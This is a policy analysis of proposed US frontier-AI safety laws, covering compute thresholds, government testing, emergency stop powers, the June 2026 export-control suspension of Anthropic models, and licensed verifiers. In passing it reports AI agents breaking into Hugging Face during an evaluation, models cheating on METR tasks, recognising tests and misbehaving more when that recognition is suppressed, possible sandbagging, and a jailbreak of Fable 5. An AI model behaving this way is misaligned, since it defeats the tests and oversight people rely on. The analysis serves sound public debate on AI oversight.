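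It is less certain whether Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, uses the same thresholds. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) attributes them to the June framework. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals, so the thresholds may well match. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic is revising part of the draft, though the changes it has announced concern state law.

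Under the FRONTIER Act, company size matters only after a developer has crossed the compute threshold. A company could spend $20 billion on AI and have no duties under the bill if none of its models took more than 10^26 operations to train. Most of the duties also apply to individual frontier models, so even a very large developer could release a smaller model without the pre-release report, whatever that model could do.

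The July text has drafting problems that a markup could fix. It counts the revenue and spending of a developer's affiliates, but defines an affiliate by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this could leave out a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. The bill also refers to its compute threshold as "subsection (l)" of a section that has numbered paragraphs and no subsections. A court could probably work out that the letter l, the twelfth in the alphabet, means paragraph 12, but correcting the reference would avoid litigation over it.

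### What counts as catastrophic risk

The definition of catastrophic risk determines which dangers a covered developer has to look for. The FRONTIER Act uses the usual thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, but the risk must be "foreseeable and material" and the harm must come from a single incident.

The model must also cause the harm in one of the ways the bill lists. It could provide help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It could carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could escape the control of its developer or user.

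These conditions exclude many harms. If criminals used a model in 1,000 separate frauds that cost $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. Property does not include the value of shares, so a cyberattack that reduced a company's market value by $5 billion would not qualify on that basis alone. The bill also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

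The exclusion for public information is harder to apply. A developer can disregard information from its model that is available in "a substantially similar form" elsewhere, as long as the other source is not a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). It could cite a textbook, for example, but not a competitor's chatbot. But a model might help a novice most by explaining published instructions and correcting mistakes. A regulator would have to decide whether that help is substantially similar to a publicly available scientific paper, and the decision could determine whether much of a model's help with biological weapons counts.

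Anthropic's framework concentrates on biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make those dangers worse. CNA reported that its draft bill would allow a model to be blocked only if the risk is imminent and comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. A model that could help build a chemical weapon would meet the FRONTIER Act's definition, but that ability alone would not be grounds for blocking it under Anthropic's bill. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents that leading AI companies recently disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Regulators would therefore have to judge these risks from tests and forecasts, without a past catastrophe for comparison.

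European rules also cover broader harms to society, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which CSIS says American bills generally omit. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is a partial exception. According to Congress Docket, its term "adverse AI incident" includes threats to critical infrastructure, significant erosion of civil liberties or markets, and "scheming behavior", as well as attempts at any of these. This broad list suits a government testing program, which can investigate a worrying result without deciding whether anyone broke the law. It would be a poor basis for fines because companies could not easily tell when they risked one.

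The Sanders–Casar bill has a compute threshold for its pause on advanced AI but defines the superintelligence it would ban by capability. That definition covers systems that exceed human cognitive ability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). But according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system need only "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or be easy to modify so that it does. The definition separately covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government.

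Under the "match" wording, a developer and a prosecutor could reasonably disagree about whether a model already on sale qualifies. Some violations carry up to 20 years in prison, and courts can strike down criminal laws too vague for people to know what they forbid. A definition with named tests and scores would be less likely to be struck down, although developers might then train their models to score just below the cutoffs.

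### Problems with the compute threshold

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute. Ho and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that needed 10^26 operations when a law passed would need only 10^25 about 27 months later. Their range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so the same drop could take from about a year and a half to almost four years. The data ended in 2023, and progress may not continue at the same pace, but even a 14-month halving time is a problem for a threshold meant to last a decade.

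More training compute also doesn't always mean a more capable model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier, weaker GPT-4.5. OpenAI did not publish the figures.

The FRONTIER Act adds the compute used for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to that of the original run, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages. For example, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and then another 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would be covered. But if a startup downloads a model that someone else trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and spends $500 fine-tuning it, the resulting model is over the threshold, and it is unclear whether the startup "trained" it and so became a frontier developer. Exempting the startup would also carry a risk,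 because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

A developer can also stay below the threshold through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of such output takes about 1.9 × 10^21 operations, roughly one fifty-thousandth of 10^26. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that a distilled model of this size beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks. That model's total compute was well below 10^25 operations, even including its original training. The FRONTIER Act does not mention distillation or clearly count the larger model's compute toward the smaller one's total. Covering every distilled model would go too far, since a student can make one cheaply, but Congress could cover only those that cost more than a set amount to produce.

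A model can also become more capable after training ends. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and one that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning uses about 100 times the computation of one that writes 1,000. The bill counts only the computation used in training, so its figure would be the same for a model answering one question as for 700 copies working together, although the July break-in at Hugging Face showed what that many agents could do.

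### Why bills still use compute

Despite these problems, compute has a practical advantage over capability because a developer can calculate it before training starts. The company has to reserve chips and plan the run, so it knows whether the model will cross the threshold and can prepare the required tests. Afterwards, the chip logs and electricity bills are hard to dispute. A law that relied on capability alone would have to make developers test their models just to determine whether its testing requirements applied. Developers could also argue over the choice of test, or get a low score by testing half-heartedly.

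The threshold also excludes almost everyone else. Assuming the chip speed in the earlier example and a price of $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, so no university laboratory would cross the threshold by accident. Reaching a 10^25 threshold would cost about $14 million, so the law could cover many more companies unless it also had a size test like Anthropic's.

LawAI, a legal think tank, makes the best case for a compromise in its comments on a draft California report. It calls compute an "excellent initial filter" and recommends combining it with other tools, such as capability evaluations, exemptions and stricter duties for some developers. The FRONTIER Act already varies its duties by company size, but it cannot cover a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even if a test shows that the model is dangerous. European law is more flexible. It presumes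 that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and regulators can also designate smaller ones.

### Changing the thresholds later

Congress could let an agency adjust the thresholds as the technology changes. The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise but not lower them. The sponsors' July *Section-by-Section Summary*, from Rep. Trahan's office, likewise refers only to authority to "increase" the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. The under secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and publish a decision on whether an increase was warranted.

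The bill requires the under secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Raising the thresholds makes sense if cheaper chips mean the bill would cover small companies whose models pose little danger. But better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, because they let developers build a dangerous model with less compute. The under secretary would have no power to lower it, even after concluding that 10^26 had become too high.

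Other proposals are less one-sided. The Sanders–Casar House bill would have its new secretary adjust the threshold every year. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a different definition by rule, but Congress would have to approve it, which might take almost as long as amending the law. Anthropic recommends that an agency review the threshold at least once a year, and says a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

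Companies have reason to worry about an agency that can extend a law to them without a vote in Congress. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, originally let the state attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. Lawmakers removed that power to meet opponents' objections, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and instead required an annual report to the legislature recommending changes. Congress could instead let the under secretary lower the compute threshold, though not below a fixed minimum such as 10^25 operations, after publishing evidence that models below the current threshold had dangerous capabilities. Under the July text, Congress would have to pass another law to cover a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.

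## Government testing before release and the power to stop a model

The bills in Congress do not always give the government both the power to test a model and the power to stop one. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill would require developers to take part in federal tests, but a developer could still release a model that did badly. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary halt a model before anyone in government had tested it.

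### The Energy Department's testing program

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would require the Energy Department to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days. Developers of models above the bill's compute threshold would have to take part and, on request, give the program whatever it needs. This could include a model's code, weights and training data, the software that runs it, and details of its design and training.

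With the weights, the department could run a model on its own computers and try removing the safeguards. It would also become a target for anyone who wanted to steal the weights, and the bill has no rules on how the department must protect them.

A developer that did not comply could not release its model, sell it or give anyone outside the company access. Failing to comply or deploying the model anyway would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. A year of violations would therefore cost at least $365 million. The largest developers could afford that minimum, so the deterrent would depend on how far above it a court would go.

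The bill does not set a safety standard that a model must meet before release. If evaluators found that a model could help design a pathogen, they would put the finding in a formal report and recommend precautions, but the developer could release the model the next day without breaking this law. The bill also does not define what counts as taking part in the testing or set a deadline for finishing a test. An energy secretary who wanted to delay a model might argue that the developer had not taken part until the testing was over. The developer would answer that it had done everything the department asked, and a court would have to decide.

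The program is largely intended to gather evidence for a later law. The energy secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it every year. The plan would include any licensing requirements the test results supported. The department would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

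Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to become an active one. The description is fair, because compulsory disclosure backed by fines is already regulation. But the prediction is doubtful, because the department could not turn its recommendations into licenses without another act of Congress.

### Senate proposals from autumn 2026

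In September, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill based on a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. Companies with the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and that the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

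A duty of care can cover dangers that nobody has yet written a test for, but a developer may not know what counts as reasonable until an official or a judge decides. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed over who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. Cruz preferred a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). He had also described the bill as covering biological or nuclear threats, which would leave out a swarm of agents breaking into computers.

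People who spoke to Gold for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) considered this the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. But the senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing it, and in January Thune loses control of the Senate floor and Cruz loses control of the Commerce Committee.

Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair that committee, was not part of the negotiations. On 7 October she published her own framework, which lists principles but has no bill text. Under it, NIST would write safety standards for frontier models, and the government and outside experts would test the models continuously. Independent auditors would check that developers met the standards before release, and developers would have to give testers the access they needed, MeriTalk reported.

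A committee aide told Roll Call that government specialists with national security expertise could test whether a model can design a biological or nuclear weapon, while outside testers might be better at finding out whether agents deceive their operators. This division seems sensible, since weapons tests can involve classified information and much of the research on deceptive agents comes from private organizations. The aide said Cantwell would work out enforcement later, possibly with civil or criminal penalties, so it is unclear whether a failed audit would stop a release. Even so, Cantwell's position has changed considerably since early 2026, when she co-sponsored a bill to have NIST's AI center develop voluntary testing standards.

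### A pause set by Congress

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bills would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development above a compute threshold, without waiting for test results. No agency would have to prove that a particular model was dangerous, because Congress would in effect have made the decision for every covered developer at once. Developers could not escape the pause by training a model to do well on a test, but the pause would also stop models that would have turned out to be harmless.

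Representative Ro Khanna's five-step plan falls between a pause and a testing program. It calls for a new federal agency, certification of new models, and liability and criminal penalties for companies, Gold reported. If developers needed a certificate before release, a model would stay off the market until someone approved it. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, by contrast, a developer that cooperates can release its model whatever the tests find. An earlier bill, introduced in the Congress that ended in January 2025, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models.

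### The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export control law to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and the company took them offline. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards meant to prevent hacking. According to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

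Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos or Fable models, even inside the United States. He did not order the company to cut off Americans, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not block only foreign nationals at short notice.

Officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards that a researcher at Amazon had found, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Anthropic said the method revealed only minor security flaws that other public models could also find. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. In a letter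 to the company, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Lutnick relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department tell a company, through an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a license because a product might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has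 sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and that it does not publish them.

These provisions probably did not cover what Lutnick did. Users reached Fable 5 over the internet, while its weights stayed with Anthropic. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software is not an export. Members of Congress had also introduced a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries' military intelligence services to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

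An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing, among other things, that the department had exceeded its statutory authority. Such a case is difficult because the 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the administration lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

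In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). He attributed it to the government's own assessment of the risks and identified CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. He also said companies now knew the department could limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the process in Trump's June executive order, even though the order's framework is voluntary.

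Export controls are a poor substitute for a safety law. They restrict who receives a technology, so a company that could verify its users' nationality could have kept offering the same flawed model to Americans. A developer with an all-American staff could also have kept using the model internally.

### Who could stop a model under the new proposals

The FRONTIER Act sets out the power to stop a model in the most detail. Section 8 of the July text on Trahan's website would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary would have to consult the under secretary for AI security but could overrule them.

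The process would begin with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination and no technical assessment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent to wait. After receiving the order, the developer would have 10 days to request a hearing at the department. The secretary would then have 30 days to decide, and would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order.

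A developer that asked for a hearing on day 10 could therefore wait until day 40 for a decision. The provisional order would expire on day 45 at the latest unless the secretary replaced it with a final order. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the secretary could renew it repeatedly with a new finding each time. Even then, a technical assessment is required only if the secretary has published methods relevant to the question, which gives a secretary who dislikes such assessments a reason not to publish any.

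A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order would normally stay in force during the case, and the court could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Until a final order followed, a court could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A secretary could therefore halt a model for up to 45 days, let the order expire and never have to defend the evidence in court. The bill limits this by forbidding a second provisional order on substantially the same facts, but 45 days is two and a half times as long as Anthropic's models were offline in June.

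Violating an order would carry civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could bring up to 10 years in prison. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, including small distilled models, even if they fell below the bill's compute threshold.

Under Anthropic's draft, a judge would decide from the start whether to suspend a model. The Commerce Department could ask the same district court for a suspension, but no other federal agency could suspend a model. Outside evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours, CNA reported. The FRONTIER Act sets the same deadline for its licensed verifiers.

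The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to stop a model after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Companies would have to remain able to shut down their systems, and defying an emergency order would cost them up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Rep. Ted Lieu wants the bill passed before this Congress ends. The SAFE AI outline, which Lau and colleagues list among November's proposals, also includes an emergency authority. The outline comes from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy.

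| Power | Who decides | Grounds | Duration | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 letter | Commerce secretary | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Until further notice | Lawsuit on narrow grounds |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Automatic bar on deployment | Developer did not take part or hand over materials | Until the developer complies | No special procedure |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Commerce secretary | Preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days | Department hearing; constitutional claims in court |
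| FRONTIER Act, final order | Commerce secretary | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | 90 days, renewable | Federal court in Washington, D.C. |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | Not public | Judge rules before the suspension |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Federal government, details undecided | Model judged unsafe | Undecided | Federal court |

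The case for involving a judge is stronger after June. Anthropic had quarreled with the administration over military uses of its models, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Just Security noted speculation that officials had singled the company out. Whether or not they did, a company in that position would want someone outside the administration to review the evidence. Anthropic has an interest in being harder to stop, but it has also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

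The argument for giving this power to the secretary is that a judge would need time to understand technical and possibly classified evidence while agents were already doing damage. But federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, sometimes before hearing the other side. Congress could also let the secretary act first and require a judge to review the order within a few days, which would keep most of the speed and remove the 45-day gap.

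The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not have prevented the June letter, because Lutnick's stated concern was foreign military intelligence and the Commerce Department could say it was acting on different grounds. If Congress wants to end this use of export controls, it will probably have to say so in the export control law itself.

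### What a pre-release test can prove

A test can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended network. Failing the test is much weaker evidence that the model can't do it, because the evaluators may have given it poor instructions or too little time, and someone else may get better results. If the government did approve Fable 5 before its release, as the person close to Anthropic said, a jailbreak changed officials' minds within three days.

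Rare behavior is also hard to rule out. Suppose evaluators run a model 1,000 times and it never tries to escape its test environment. A statistical rule of thumb is that if something happens in none of *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, which here is 0.3%. If customers then ran the model a million times a day, it could attempt up to about 3,000 escapes a day without contradicting the test. A larger test would lower that figure, but only if the model behaved the same way with customers as with evaluators.

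Even a clear test may not produce a single score. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. In June 2026 it published three results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The results differ because METR used different ways of scoring attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as failures gives the lowest figure, and counting them as successes gives the highest. METR did not consider the figures robust.

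If a law barred the release of models with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass on the first figure and fail on the other two. The developer would argue for counting cheating as failure. But a model that cheats on a long task may be more worrying than one that gives up, so that rule would reward the wrong behavior. Any pass mark therefore needs a scoring rule that someone other than the developer sets before the test. A separate score for cheating would also help.

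Models can also recognize that they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

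Both findings concern models more than a year old, and Daniel Kokotajlo's Senate testimony in September suggests that the problem has grown since. The problem matters most for tests of conduct, such as whether an agent obeys its limits. Tests of ability are less affected, although a model could deliberately do badly on them to look harmless. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department would arrange "blind model evaluations" where feasible. If that means hiding the test from the model, it will get harder as models improve, because evaluators will need settings that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary work.

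### Incidents before release

Some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that their developers were still training or evaluating. In July, agents broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation, and one of the models involved was unreleased. A law that required testing only before release would not yet have applied to that model, even though the evaluation put other people's computers at risk.

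The AI Kill Switch Act covers only systems that companies offer to third parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", as Broadband Breakfast pointed out. Read literally, either condition could exclude the breach that prompted the bill. The sponsors presumably did not want companies to report every simulated attack, but they could have excluded only incidents that stay inside the test environment.

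The Hawley–Blumenthal bill applies earlier. It counts a company as a covered developer once it takes steps to start a training run, so the Energy Department could ask for information well before release. But the bill's ban on deployment applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody, so the department could not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders do cover development and internal use. But the secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk to use one against a swarm like July's, and that risk might not be obvious in the first hours of a break-in.

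In a coalition letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked senators to require independent evaluation before internal as well as external deployment. This would catch more dangerous models, but it is unclear when internal deployment begins. A company may use dozens of unfinished versions of a model, and fully evaluating each would be impractical. Congress could require an evaluation before the company uses the first version that can act on the internet or work on the company's own code, since those versions can do the most damage from inside the company.

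### Delay, capacity and competition

Mandatory testing delays access for people who would benefit from a model. For a model that finds security flaws, they include engineers who would use it to fix their own systems. Congress could limit the wait with a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that requires a CAISI evaluation before release but lets the developer go ahead if CAISI does not finish in time. The requirement would therefore guarantee a completed evaluation only if CAISI could keep up, and CAISI could not block the release even if it did finish. The government can also give some users early access, as it did in June when it approved Mythos 5 for organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

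The more serious objection is that CAISI lacks capacity. It has $10 million a year and no permanent director, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill provides no new money for the Energy Department's program. The department's national laboratories have large computers and staff cleared for secret work, but they have other jobs. The government can evidently ask for large sums when it considers a technology dangerous enough. The Commerce Department's export control bureau wants to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, and the increase alone is about 18 times CAISI's whole budget.

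The Institute for Security and Technology argues that government testing could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch, because there are only about five frontier laboratories. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* recommends that the government start the testing and hand some of it to approved private organizations as they develop. Both arguments depend on Congress paying for enough evaluators. If Congress required testing without funding it, developers would face long delays or tests too superficial to find much.

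Trump and many Republicans object most to anything that might help China catch up. Trump also sees the AI industry as driving the stock market, according to the Associated Press. Delaying a release by a few weeks for testing could matter if the leading American and Chinese models were very close, and a test that leaked model weights would be worse than no test. But in June Trump's administration restricted two leading American models because it feared that foreign military intelligence might use them, so it evidently accepts that releasing a model can also help China.

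An unpredictable power to stop models also makes U.S. developers less competitive. Semafor reported that European officials and other allies were frustrated during the June suspension that their access depended on decisions in Washington. A foreign company with that experience has a reason to look for another supplier, and published criteria and deadlines would give it less reason to leave. They would not slow Chinese developers, so Cantwell's framework also calls for talks with allies on common standards and a direct line to Beijing for AI emergencies.

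## Independent audits and licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would leave routine checks to private organizations that developers hire and the Commerce Department supervises. Under the July text, large developers would need an annual audit. Very large developers, of which there are roughly five, would also need ongoing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO).

### Following a plan and having a good plan

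Both reviews start with a document the bill calls a frontier AI framework. In it, a large developer explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, uses outside assessors, protects model weights, and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The developer would normally have a year from the law's enactment to publish its framework, and would then have to follow it. Violating the framework could cost the developer up to $1 million a day.

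The annual audit checks whether the developer "substantially complied" with its framework. For example, a developer might promise in its framework to ask each new model 200 biology questions and to hold back any model that answers more than 80% correctly. If a new model gets 70% and the developer releases it, the auditor would correctly report that the developer followed its framework. But the questions may have been badly chosen, or the developer may have tested the model without the internet access it will have when customers use it. An independent verification organization (IVO) would have to consider those faults, because its job is to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate.

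If nobody makes that second judgment, a company has a reason to promise little, since a modest plan is easier to follow. The under secretary for AI security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, but the bill leaves developers to identify their own risk thresholds. A developer that spent $9 billion on AI over three years would be below the very large tier, so it would need an audit but not an IVO.

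Under the bill's test of adequacy, a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a verifier values a model's benefits at $50 billion and estimates a 1% chance of it contributing to a $2 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the model passes. At a 3% chance, the expected loss is $60 billion, so the model fails. No current test can reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% one, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The bill also doesn't specify how to weigh deaths against revenue, or whether benefits to a developer's customers can offset a danger to everyone else.

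### Getting and losing a license

The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Very large developers would have a year from the first license to hire a verifier, so the duty would never begin if no organization qualified. If the first license came six months after the rules, assessments might not begin until two years after enactment.

An applicant would submit a plan listing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, its subcontractors and how it would keep up with the technology. Before granting a license, the under secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is "adequate to ensure" acceptable protection. No applicant could meet a strict reading of this standard, because evaluators cannot yet guarantee that any frontier model is safe. The under secretary would probably have to interpret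 it loosely or grant no licenses.

The under secretary would have to revoke the license of a verifier that lost its independence, relied on obsolete methods or neglected its duties. The under secretary would also have to revoke the license if a model the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the verifier showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This exception gives verifiers a good reason to be candid. However, catastrophic failures are rare, and a lenient verifier could work for years before one exposed it.

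The bill's conflict-of-interest rules are incomplete. For the annual audit, the bill bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result, but it does not repeat either ban for IVOs. Instead, the under secretary would write rules on IVOs' funding and on checks of their staff and leaders. Congress could easily copy the two bans into the IVO section.

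Lawsuits would put little pressure on verifiers, because the bill protects them from claims over catastrophic harm caused by models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $5 billion in property to a cyberattack could not sue the verifier if nobody was hurt. Without some protection, a single disaster could bankrupt a verifier, so few organizations might take on the work. But this protection is so broad that only the threat of losing a license would do much to discourage careless work.

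The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would report to Congress every year on how many verifiers hold licenses, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. It would recommend changes, though it would have no power over the verifiers. Its first report would be due a year after enactment, possibly before any verifier had assessed a developer.

### After an unfavorable report

Very large developers would have to give their IVO prompt access to staff, systems and unredacted records. They could impose reasonable security rules to protect trade secrets, and the IVO would have to describe any important limits on its access in its report. Annual auditors would get similar access, but developers could forbid them from copying documents or taking notes.

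At least every six months, an IVO would send a report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time. If a report arrived on 1 March, the developer would have until 15 March to describe how it was responding to any recommendations. The verifier would then have a week to give an opinion on whether that response was adequate. By 31 March, the developer would have to send the opinion to the under secretary and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. If the verifier concluded that new evidence undermined an earlier favorable finding, it would have to issue another report within seven days.

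The IVO section does not expressly require the developer to carry out the recommendations. It sets fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, missing a filing or misrepresenting what the developer has done, but not for leaving a weakness in place. The licensing rules would have to cover "circumstances mandating corrective action". That might let the under secretary demand a fix, but a developer could argue that the phrase applies only to verifiers.

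The bill's 72-hour warning to the commerce secretary applies only to an imminent catastrophic risk. A serious weakness that did not yet pose an imminent danger would bring only a critical report and some bad publicity. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the licensed-verifier model and supports the bill, also sees this gap and wants the government to be able to push companies to fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

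### Rival proposals and company positions

Anthropic's draft bill would also have private evaluators review developers and their models periodically. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, though it is unclear whether the department could turn away a weak applicant. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. As CNA describes the draft, evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the reporting period starts when the verifier identifies the danger. If an evaluator found an imminent risk in the second week of a six-week review, Anthropic's wording could allow a month's delay before the 72 hours started. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

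The SAFE AI Act began with a 19 November outline that called for safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, said the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work. On 2 December, the sponsors released a discussion draft in which the evaluators would come from the government, Targeted News Service reported.

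According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), these government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim considers the bill the strongest of the current ones but criticizes the 18-month wait before most of its measures would take effect. The FRONTIER Act's assessments could take even longer to start.

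Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs) but also require the government to approve each advanced model before release.

| Proposal | Who checks | What an unfavorable result can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Auditor hired by the developer | Published findings, and fines for breaking the framework |
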